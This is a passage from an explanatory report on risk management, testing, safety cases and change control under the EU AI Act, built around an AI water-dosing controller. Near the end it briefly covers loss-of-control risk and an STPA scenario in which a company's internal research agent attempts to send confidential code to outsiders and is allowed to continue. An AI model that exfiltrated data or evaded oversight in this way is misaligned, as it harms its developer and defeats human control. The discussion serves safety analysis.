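The total of one breach in 125 years covers only the listed scenarios, so the true rate is higher by an unknown amount. The supplier can test the third column in a simulator, but the second column comes from plant records and may change when the city grows.

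Some scenarios resist testing altogether, such as a waterworks that gradually neglects maintenance. For these, Leveson proposes replacing likelihood with the strength of the available controls, for example on a four-step scale:

1. The design can eliminate the cause.
2. The design can make the cause rarer or keep it under control.
3. The system or its operators can detect the cause and limit the damage.
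4. Only training and procedures are available.

The scale resembles the order of measures in Article 9(5), so the supplier can use one analysis for both. But two controls on the same step can differ greatly in how well they work, and Leveson accepts that the scale may be too simple.

Article 9(8) requires probabilistic thresholds for testing, but Article 9(5) requires only that residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", not a numerical probability for every hazard. The supplier can therefore reasonably give numbers where tests produce them and a reasoned judgement elsewhere. That judgement must still address how likely the harm is, because the Act's definition of risk includes probability.

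### How many tests are enough

ROB-1 lets the chlorine leave its permitted range in no more than 1 in 1,000 sensor freezes. Suppose the supplier freezes the sensor $n$ times and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, the supplier needs enough trials to push that chance down to 5%:

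$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

This gives 2,995 trials for 1 in 1,000 and about 3 million for 1 in a million. Each ROB-1 trial covers an hour of operation, so 2,995 trials take 125 days on a test rig and 3 million take about 340 years. In a simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time, 2,995 trials take three hours and 3 million take 125 days.

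If the system fails once, 2,995 trials are no longer enough. A plan that allows one failure needs 4,742 trials, and the supplier has to choose it beforehand. If the supplier plans for 2,995 trials but would extend the test to 4,742 after one failure, a system that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing, because it has two opportunities to pass. This is a practical reason for the rule in Article 9(8) that providers define thresholds in advance.

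The formula also assumes independent trials. If the supplier freezes the sensor 100 times on each of 30 simulated days, and the outcome depends mainly on that day's water demand, the supplier has effectively run closer to 30 trials than 3,000. Thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 9.5%. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists independence and stationarity (conditions not changing over time) among the assumptions that statistical arguments are sensitive to.

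Its own example shows how easy it is to omit such caveats. An organisation accepts an AI system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the approved threshold of 0.25. If that score were a failure rate from nine failures in 50 tests, the true rate could be as high as 0.29, at 95% confidence. The supplier should compare that upper limit, not the estimate, with the threshold.

Engineers usually reach very low breach rates by combining mechanisms. If the AI system fails in 1 case in 1,000 and an independent cut-off misses 1 in 1,000 of those failures, a breach occurs in 1 case in a million. But if 1 in 100 of the AI system's failures has a cause that also disables the cut-off, a breach occurs in about 1 case in 91,000, roughly eleven times as often. Instruments shared by the AI system and the cut-off can cause such joint failures, so the supplier's list of them belongs with the test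 results.

### What the probability refers to

A rate means little unless the supplier states which event it counts. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the same system can look safe or dangerous depending on which event is counted. If the chance of a breach in each ten-minute control step is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one breach in a year of 52,560 steps is 41%.

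Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider picks whichever interpretation makes its system look less risky, and recommend reporting estimates under several interpretations. For the dosing plant, the supplier could state the failure rate per fault, per control step and per year. A provider also has a reason to collect less data if it treats "never observed" as "probability zero". Using the upper confidence limit reverses this incentive, because a provider that runs more trials without a failure can claim a lower risk. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is 26% after ten trials without a failure and 0.1% after 2,995.

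### Thresholds for the monitor

A monitor's performance is hard to judge when hazards are rare. Suppose 1 control step in 10,000 is hazardous, and the monitor detects 95% of hazardous steps and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal ones.

| In one year | Steps | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 5.3 | 5 |
| Normal | 52,555 | 526 |
| Total | 52,560 | about 530 |

Only about five of the 530 alarms are real, so operators will probably stop taking them seriously. The monitor also misses a hazardous step about once every four years.

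The supplier should set separate thresholds for missed hazards and for false alarms per week, rather than one for accuracy. This monitor is right in 99% of steps, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.99%. To make half the alarms real, the supplier would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%. Requiring alarms in two consecutive steps might achieve that if false alarms were independent, but their causes often last longer than ten minutes. The rule would also delay every real alarm by a step.

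To show with 95% confidence that the monitor detects at least 95% of hazards, the supplier has to test it on 59 hazardous steps without a miss. The plant produces only about five such steps a year, so collecting 59 would take about 12 years, and the supplier has to create faults in a simulator instead. It can measure false alarms on its plentiful recorded data from normal operation.

### Who decides what is acceptable

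CEN-CENELEC's draft leaves the provider to decide whether one breach in 125 years is acceptable. These calculations alone can't be used to decide that. The draft places the policy for setting acceptability criteria under management responsibilities, has separate processes for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, and includes an annex on the objective evidence behind the criteria.

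Levy and Perl would have a public authority set the acceptance threshold. They compare it to a speed limit, which reflects the number of accidents society tolerates for the sake of mobility. A published limit would stop each provider from choosing the standard its own system must meet. However, the authority would have to choose limits for résumé rankers, power grids and waterworks, and if it chose the wrong range of conditions, systems would be certified against the wrong dangers. Public limits are best suited to uses, such as drinking water, that have many similar systems and a measurable harm.

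Until such limits exist, the supplier can borrow a rule from another industry:

| Rule | Test | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Is the rate below a set number? | Somebody has to justify the number |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Would a further reduction cost grossly more than it is worth? | Depends on putting a price on harm |
| No worse than before | Is the new system at least as safe as the one it replaces? | Needs good data on the old system |

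The comparison with the old system is attractive because customers understand it. Leveson used a similar goal in a NASA project on air traffic control, which was to keep new tools from degrading an already high level of safety. But if the waterworks had one breach in 20 years of manual control, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one breach in four years to one in almost 800 years, so you couldn't tell from the records whether one in 125 years is an improvement.

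ALARP comes from British safety law. Suppose a second cut-off costs €100,000 over 20 years and lowers the expected number of breaches from 0.008 to 0.002 a year, preventing 0.12 breaches in total. If a breach does €500,000 of harm, the benefit is €60,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the cut-off. Under ALARP, the supplier would probably have to fit it, because a cost of 1.7 times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. On the strict reading of "technically feasible" in Article 9(5)(a), cost would not matter.

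Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, uses ALARP to interpret the whole Act. In this reading, prohibited practices are intolerable whatever their benefits, high-risk systems are tolerable if the provider has reduced their risks as far as reasonably practicable, and the remaining systems are mostly unregulated. This fits the Act's structure well, but Article 9 does not contain the phrase "reasonably practicable" or a test of gross disproportion. The supplier can use ALARP to explain its decisions, but a court may not accept it as the legal standard.

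### Fundamental rights

Multiplying probability by severity is more controversial when the harm is to a fundamental right. The supplier's third loss, L-3, is the misuse of records about operators. With few operators and a small chance of misuse, the expected harm would be tiny next to that of an overdose, so a supplier that ranked risks by expected harm might never address the misuse. Critics argue that rights exist to limit what an organisation may do to a few people for the benefit of many.

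Severity also lacks a natural unit. Courts sometimes assign a monetary value to a violation. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. A monetary value for harm to free expression or the rule of law is much harder to defend, so many researchers use ordered categories such as low, medium and high.

Multiplying probability by severity is unreliable when severity is rated in ordered categories. Suppose a medium harm has a probability of 30% and a high harm has a probability of 10%. If medium counts as 2 and high as 3, the products are 0.6 and 0.3, and the medium harm ranks first. If medium counts as 10 and high as 100, the products are 3 and 10, and the high harm ranks first. Both scales place high above medium, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

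Gasiola and colleagues propose assessing severity first and estimating probability only for harms above a certain severity. They argue that the Act already works this way. With some exceptions, it prohibits police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, regardless of how likely harm is in a given case. Most of their evidence concerns how the Act classifies systems, however, whereas Article 9(5) deals with the risk that remains in a system the Act allows. Teichmann notes that the Act gives no numerical thresholds for harms to rights.

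For L-3, the severity-first approach would still give a sensible result. If a specialist judged the ranking of operators to be a serious interference, the supplier would keep limiting access to the records even if misuse seemed unlikely. It would then use probability to help decide which safeguards to build first.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects evidence to a claim. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. The Act does not require one by name, but the supplier can use it to organise the technical documentation and to explain why the plant is safe, which test reports alone do not do.

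Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the idea to British industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The usual notations build on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments from the 1950s. For one claim about the dosing plant, Toulmin's six elements could be:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
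| Claim | A frozen chlorine sensor rarely leads to a breach |
| Data | 2,995 simulated freezes without a breach |
| Warrant, which links the data to the claim | The simulated freezes resemble real ones |
| Backing for the warrant | Maintenance records from similar waterworks |
| Rebuttal, an exception to the claim | A sensor may drift slowly instead of freezing |
| Qualifier | 95% confidence, for flows of 150 to 500 cubic metres an hour |

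The table makes it easier to see where the argument could fail. Suppose the simulator uses the same equation for the mixing tank as the safety filter. If the equation is wrong, the filter and the test share the error, and all 2,995 trials may still pass. Hawkins calls this kind of challenge "undercutting", because it removes the reason to believe the claim without showing that the claim is false. The supplier could respond by repeating some trials on the test rig, which uses real water instead of the equation.

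### Nimrod and the paperwork problem

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Their safety case missed the key dangers, and Haddon-Cave judged it "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

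Critics and defenders of safety cases both cite Nimrod. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it as an example of a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments instead of making the system safer. But Haddon-Cave also concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss.

Leveson, who set out the main critique in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), makes the deeper objection that people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson adds that reviewers have the same bias, and that regulators cannot realistically have the expertise to judge each argument on its own terms. Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020), a blog report of a talk by Leveson,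 summarises the alternative, which is for engineers to use hazard analysis to design safety into the system, because it can find problems but cannot prove that none exist.

The accident record does not settle the dispute. Leveson wrote that offshore oil production, which had adopted safety cases, had much higher accident rates than some other industries. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* disputes this. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) reports that the recurring major accidents in the North Sea stopped after the safety case regime began. Technology and inspections changed over the same period, so this is weak evidence that the written cases stopped the accidents.

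Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some criticisms of safety cases because they rest on false premises, such as that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. They accept confirmation bias as a credible concern. Hawkins's later method is meant to counter it by making developers pause after each level of the argument and look for reasons it might be wrong. The method also separates the argument that a risk is under control from the reasons to trust the evidence, so that readers can find the risk argument without reading through staff qualifications and process descriptions. Hawkins demonstrates the method on a simplified insulin pump, which shows how it works but not whether it prevents accidents.

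Leveson's preferred alternative, prescriptive rules based on past experience, suits technologies with a long record of accidents. Learned controllers don't yet have such a record, and the Act contains few prescriptive technical rules for them. The dosing plant's supplier therefore has to argue that its system is safe. It can reduce the bias by starting the safety case during design and paying a separate team to find scenarios that would invalidate it. If the team finds none in a year, the supplier should check whether the team is searching hard enough.

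### Who checks the evidence

The dosing plant falls under point 2 of Annex III. The European Commission's *Article 43* page prescribes internal control for points 2 to 8, which means the provider assesses its own system. The page does not yet include the July 2026 amendments, but *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment*, a commercial guide written after them, lists the same route. Under the procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the provider must check its quality management system and technical documentation, and verify that the design process and post-release monitoring match that documentation. According to the text from Osborne Clarke, the provider then assumes responsibility for compliance by signing the declaration of conformity.

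The same company can therefore choose the thresholds, run the tests, write the argument and approve it. It can make the argument more credible by having someone outside the project approve the thresholds and by storing a dated copy of them before testing starts. It can also pay for an outside review, although the Act does not require one.

Stricter rules apply to the biometric systems in point 1. Their providers can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Where neither exists, a notified body must assess the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can examine the training and test data, and run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. For AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, the assessment under the product law also covers the AI requirements. When a notified body is responsible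 for the assessment, its identification number appears next to the CE marking.

An outside assessor has less reason than the provider to want the system to pass, but can still fail to catch problems, as QinetiQ did in the Nimrod case. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, and the assessor sees mainly what the provider has documented. An assessor who only checks that the file contains a failure rate won't notice that the simulator shares an equation with the filter. Outside assessment is most useful when the assessor can repeat some tests and add its own scenarios.

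The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, without a new law. Under Article 43(6), it must consider how well internal control prevents or minimises risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

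## Changing the system after release

A system may still need to change after the dosing plant's supplier has signed the declaration of conformity and the waterworks has switched it on. A setting that was safe in the first year may not be safe in the third, so control engineers keep a system safe by measuring how it behaves and adjusting it. However, the conformity assessment covers the version in the technical documentation, so the easiest way to stay within the law is to leave the system alone.

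In the feedback loop from the background section, with $K = 0.3$, deviations die out as long as $a$ stays below 1.3. If changes at the plant raise $a$ to 1.4, the factor $a-K$ becomes 1.1 and every deviation grows by 10% per step, even though the software hasn't changed. Raising $K$ to 0.9 lowers the factor to 0.5 and makes the loop stable again, but the waterworks would then be running a controller that nobody has assessed.

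Learned systems are especially vulnerable to this. Ullrich and colleagues warn that the performance of these systems can fall rapidly once conditions differ from those in training, and that sensor noise, production tolerances and recalibration can be expected to cause small differences in physical plants. Some AI systems respond by learning during operation, which the researchers call a counterpart to feedback control. Because these systems keep changing, there is no single version to approve.

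### When a change requires a new assessment

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current deployer continues to use the system. The European Union's July 2026 amendments left both provisions unchanged.

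The Act sets no threshold for when a change "affects" compliance. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. It also refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, which, read literally, would cover almost every update.

Older product law suggests a narrower reading. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, draws on the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding handbook on product rules. Under the Blue Guide, a modified product counts as new only if the change alters its performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a different hazard or raises the risk. An update that only lowers the risk would not qualify. The manufacturer also doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect.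 In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines for the AI Act. CERRE recommends that these guidelines list changes that do and don't qualify, as EU guidance on medical device software already does.

A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning a change in advance. Article 43(4) expressly allows this only for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems are not substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation under point 2(f) of Annex IV. The dosing system does not learn after release, so its supplier has to rely on Article 3(23), which excludes planned changes to any kind of system from the definition of substantial modification.

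Even so, the sentence on learning systems still has a purpose. The provider of a system that changes by itself cannot describe each new version in advance, only the limits on how it will change, and the sentence confirms that describing those limits is enough. CERRE also treats the two as separate grounds.

If an update makes the monitor miss too many overdoses, the system breaches Article 15, even if the update was planned and does not count as a substantial modification.

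### Writing a change plan

The Act doesn't prescribe a format for planned changes. The supplier's plan has to let someone else decide later, without guessing, whether a particular change falls inside it. For the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm, it could look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What may change? | The anomaly score that triggers an alarm, now 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
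| Within what bounds? | 0.70 to 0.85, with at most one change a month |
| On what data? | The last 90 days of plant records and newly simulated faults, none of it used for training |
| Which tests must it pass? | 59 simulated hazardous steps without a miss, no more than one false alarm a week, and a test of the whole plant |
| How does the supplier undo it? | The software keeps the old value and restores it after a missed hazard or three false alarms in a week; the operator can also restore it |

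For a single threshold, the supplier can validate the whole range by testing its two ends, because raising the threshold can only increase missed hazards and lowering it can only increase false alarms. If the system misses few enough hazards at 0.85 and raises few enough false alarms at 0.70, it passes both tests at every value in between.

Two settings that are safe separately can be dangerous in alternation. Suppose a process has two deviations, $(p, q)$. At each step, one setting changes them to $(2q, 0)$, and the other changes them to $(0, 2p)$. From $(1, 1)$, either setting alone brings both deviations to zero in two steps. If the software alternates between the settings, the deviations become $(2, 0)$, $(0, 4)$, $(8, 0)$ and so on, with the nonzero value doubling each time. Testing each setting separately would not reveal the problem. A plan for a controller should therefore limit how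 often its settings change, and a controller that adapts continuously needs evidence about the adaptation itself.

Repeated updates can also reduce a safety margin. If each update is allowed to lower the monitor's hazard detection rate by one percentage point, a monitor that starts at 98% can be at 94% after four updates, so the plan also needs a fixed minimum. Repeated testing makes a monitor more likely to pass by chance. A monitor that detects exactly 95% of hazards has a 39% chance of passing the 59-step test at least once in ten attempts. The supplier should record failed attempts and limit their number.

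The test of the whole plant is needed because a planned change to one system can disrupt another. CERRE gives the example of a hospital in which one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The first provider recalibrates its system under a declared plan, which improves accuracy for elderly patients. The ratings sent to the ward system now have a different meaning, so its warnings may get worse even though nobody has changed it. The same could happen at the dosing plant if the supplier made the controller respond faster. The monitor learned what normal commands look like from the old controller, so it might treat the new commands as abnormal and keep handing over to the fallback.

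### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more experience with such plans. According to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, the agency had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, having proposed a framework in 2019 for changing them and issued final guidance in 2024. The current version of that guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

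A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the manufacturer then needs no new application for each change the plan covers, though other changes can still require one. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper on surgical technology, lists the three parts of a plan: a description of the modifications, a protocol with acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and an assessment of benefits and risks. The dosing plant's table covers the first two. For the third, the supplier would have to consider, for example, how operators react to more frequent alarms.

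*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The retrained version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on test data from patients who were not in the training data. The developers also compared it with the previous version in subgroups of patients to confirm it was not meaningfully worse. The fixed targets prevent performance from declining gradually over successive updates, which comparisons with the previous version alone would allow.

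Plans were still uncommon in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised that year (16.7%), 15 of them in radiology. The final guidance was new and some devices may not need updates, so the low share doesn't show that manufacturers dislike the plans. The count also doesn't show how many manufacturers later used their plans.

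The FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer may rely on it. The dosing plant's supplier assesses its own system, so it also approves its own plan, and nobody outside the company has to agree that the bounds are sensible. CERRE says that how broad to make the initial assessment is a strategic choice for providers. A supplier could be tempted to write that it "may retrain the monitor as needed", which would make almost any update a planned one.

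Such a clause should fail, because it doesn't identify a change that anyone could have assessed. For learning systems, recital 128 requires the provider to have determined the changes in advance and assessed them. The supplier should hold its own plan to the same standard and declare only a range of changes it has tested. An outside review of the plan would be more useful than a review of a single update, since one badly chosen range can let through years of changes.

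### Three changes at the dosing plant

After a year, the supplier wants to make three changes.

| Change | In the plan? | Effect on compliance or purpose | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the alarm threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 | Yes | Stays within tested limits | No new assessment |
| Retrain the monitor for a new type of chlorine sensor | No | Probably affects accuracy and robustness | Probably a new assessment |
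| Let the controller dose a second chemical | No | Changes the intended purpose | New assessment |

Changing the threshold is the easy case, provided the tests in the plan succeed. The software should reject values outside the range, because the waterworks might otherwise set the threshold to 0.95 to silence false alarms. CERRE describes a similar problem in recruitment, where a company adjusts scoring weights through the vendor's settings page and shifts the risk without changing any code.

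Suppose the waterworks replaces sensor B with an optical model that responds faster and fails in different ways. The supplier's evidence that the monitor detects hazards came from the old sensor, so it no longer supports that claim. The supplier could have covered retraining the monitor on another year of data from the old sensor in the plan. It could also have covered the replacement, since sensors wear out, by listing the sensor types it had tested. If the plan doesn't list the new type, the supplier should treat the change as substantial. It can keep its test results for the pump and the cut-off valve, but it has to check whether sensors B and C are now the same model. If they are, one design fault could disable both the monitor and the cut-off.

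The second chemical is sodium hydroxide, which makes the water less acidic and protects the pipes. Adding it gives the controller a new purpose and the plant a new hazard. It also weakens the older evidence, because chlorine kills germs less effectively in more alkaline water and 0.2 mg per litre may no longer be enough. The old tests of the chlorine range would not reveal this, since they would all still pass. The supplier therefore has to start again from the hazard analysis rather than just add a chapter on sodium hydroxide to the file.

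The wording of Article 3(23) seems to have allowed the supplier to plan for the second chemical, but only if the initial assessment covered dosing both chemicals. That would have meant doing the same work earlier.

### Monitoring after release as a feedback loop

A provider can only make useful changes if it knows how the system performs in use. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, including, where relevant, data on its interaction with other AI systems. They must base this work on a monitoring plan in their technical documentation. The European Union's amending regulation requires the Commission to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems apply.

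Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. The waterworks must inform the supplier of such incidents, and the supplier then reports them to the authority.

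In control terms, these duties form an outer loop around the faster ones inside the plant:

| Loop | What it measures | Who or what responds | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Chlorine at sensor C | A valve | Minutes |
| Operator | Readings and alarms | The operator | 12 minutes to an hour |
| Supplier's monitoring | Trends in the logs | The supplier's engineers | Weeks to months |
| Incident reporting | Serious harm | The authority | Up to 15 days for the report, then the investigation |

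The 15 days run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. An infection from underdosed water is slow to trace to the plant, so the period may begin long after the harm. The limit is shorter for a death, at ten days, and for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, at two days.

Only serious incidents must be reported, too. A night of overdosed water that makes nobody ill is probably not a serious incident, so the supplier need not report it to the authority. The supplier should still count every such night in its own monitoring. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices likewise discusses monitoring plans that detect data drift, a gradual change in the inputs that can be seen before anyone is hurt.

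Cybersecurity law requires faster reporting. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, has required reports within 24 hours, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Jones Day. A briefing by another firm, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), specifies that manufacturers must report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The authorities can therefore warn other users while an attack is spreading. A flaw in the dosing monitor could threaten every waterworks that uses it, but the AI Act's reporting duty begins only after serious harm at one of them.

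The delay matters because the outer loop can only deal with hazards that develop more slowly than it responds. Suppose building work upstream changes the river, and the controller increasingly underestimates how much chlorine the morning water uses up. The day's lowest chlorine concentration starts at 1.2 mg per litre and falls by 0.01 each day, so it reaches the limit of 0.2 after 100 days.

| Step | Days |
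|---|---|
| Wait for the monthly log review | 30 |
| Find the cause | 10 |
| Retrain and test the controller | 20 |
| Install the update | 10 |
| Total for a planned change | 70 |
| New conformity assessment, if necessary | 60 |
| Total for an unplanned change | 130 |

A planned update arrives 30 days before the concentration reaches the limit, but an unplanned one arrives 30 days after, so in this case the change plan is a safety measure. If the concentration fell by 0.05 a day, it would reach the limit in 20 days, and neither update would arrive in time. The monitor would have to detect the decline and switch to the fallback, which doses enough chlorine for storm water. The supplier should compare how fast each hazard develops with how fast the loop meant to catch it responds.

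### Postponed safety fixes

A rule that makes changes expensive can discourage good ones. Suppose the supplier had released the plant with its original monitor and later discovered that the monitor needed the flow signal. Adding the signal would change the monitor's architecture and so require an assessment. The supplier might delay the fix until next year's major update to pay for one assessment instead of two, and the plant would run with a known fault until then.

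Industry groups have warned of this incentive. The Cybersecurity Coalition, which represents companies' interests, reports in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) that it was concerned a security update to an older product could bring the whole product under the new law. The Commission clarified in response that only the substantially modified part must comply. In medicine, the white paper on digital surgery predicts that regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements if manufacturers lack good change control plans.

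These warnings come from people with a stake in lighter rules, and neither document identifies a fix that a company held back. The Commission's clarification shows that it took the concern seriously, but not how often companies delay fixes. Better evidence would compare how long manufacturers took to release a fix after discovering a fault, for changes that needed a new approval and changes that didn't.

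For systems already under the AI Act, however, Article 20 requires a provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system it has reason to think does not comply. A supplier that knowingly leaves the monitor's fault in place therefore breaches the Act. The dosing plant's supplier carries out its own assessment, so it doesn't have to wait for a notified body. It can also switch the plant to the conventional fallback until the corrected monitor is ready, although this uses more chlorine. A provider whose system has no safe fallback must either keep running it with a known fault or stop the service.

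The incentive to wait is strongest for older systems. Their exemption under Article 111(2) lasts until their design changes significantly, and recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation extends it to new units of the same type and model. After a significant change, the provider must "fully comply" with the high-risk rules. A supplier that sold its first dosing system in November 2027 could go on selling the same design for years, and would have to pay for full compliance only if it improved the design significantly. Article 20 also does not apply to such a system, though product liability and water safety law may still give the supplier reasons to act. If the system is intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

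This is harsher than the Cyber Resilience Act's approach to older products, which requires only the modified part to comply. The Commission could reduce the difference by stating in its guidelines that a correction which only lowers risk is not a significant design change. Recital 39 of the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), already takes a similar approach. It treats a software update as substantial if it changes the product's purpose in an unforeseen way, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the cybersecurity risk.

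Exempting everything a company labels a safety fix would go too far, because fixes can create new hazards. The hold that overdosed the water was a safety mechanism, and its designers believed it could only reduce risk. A workable rule would let a provider install an urgent correction after testing the affected parts, notify the authority the same day, and complete the rest of the assessment within a fixed period. The provider would also need to keep a copy of the faulty version. After a serious incident, Article 73(6) forbids investigations that alter the system in a way that could obscure the causes, unless the provider has already told the authorities.

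## Applying the method to developers of general-purpose models

The dosing plant's supplier could set limits for its controller because it knew what the controller was for. The developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind ChatGPT or Claude, has no intended purpose to work from. One model may write software, summarise medical records and operate a web browser, and the developer learns about many of these uses only after release. The developer therefore has no equivalent of the range from 0.2 to 5 mg per litre, and cannot write a requirement like ROB-1 for the model as a whole.

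Legislators have therefore regulated how developers manage risk. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A company that builds a high-risk system on the model must still meet Articles 8 to 15 for that system.

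Much of a developer's design work under these duties is organisational, such as deciding who sets the risk thresholds, who is told about an alarm and who may switch a model off. STAMP treats managers and procedures as parts of the control structure, so several researchers have tried its methods on AI developers.

### What the rules require

In the EU, most of the detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can show compliance with the AI Act by adhering to the code. The list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

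Under the first commitment in that chapter, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, signatories adopt a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" that outlines how they manage systemic risk. They must also define in advance which risks they will accept, hold back or restrict a model that exceeds those limits, and assign responsibility for systemic risk throughout the organisation. The risks they must consider include loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the code's definition, which refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

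The code does not have the legal effect of a harmonised standard. According to European Parliament Research, only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. The technical basis is also unsettled. Signatories recognise that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge" (*Code of Practice for GPAI*, 2025, a copy of the safety chapter).

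California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The framework must describe the developer's risk thresholds and mitigations, and how the developer reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The law sets no standard for the quality of the framework, so a company could lawfully publish a weak one as long as it followed it.

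New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows a similar pattern. The version the legislature first passed would also have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the closest any of the three came to a design constraint, but the amendments agreed with the governor removed it.

| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
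| Status | Voluntary way to show compliance with Article 55 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Main documents | Framework and a report on each model, both for the Commission's AI Office | Published framework, report on each new model, and regular summaries of internal risk for the state | Published framework |
| Incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

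### An STPA of an internal research agent

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) starts from a hypothetical case published by other researchers, in which an AI company uses a language model internally as a research agent. The agent runs experiments and can read confidential code, but the company does not know whether it can trust the agent. The main hazard is that the agent sends the code to outsiders.

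The control structure lists 13 parts inside the company, including the employee who assigns the tasks, the team that maintains the safeguards and the agent itself. Mylius asked STPA's usual four questions about each command. For example, the safeguards team's order to shut the agent down is unsafe if it comes too late.

In Mylius's scenario for this command, the team detects an attempt to send out code but lets the agent continue. The company wants to finish a high-priority project, the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers, and the team believes that closer monitoring will be enough. A better detector would not have helped, because the team already knew about the attempt. The problem lies in the company's chain of command, so testing the model alone would not have revealed it.

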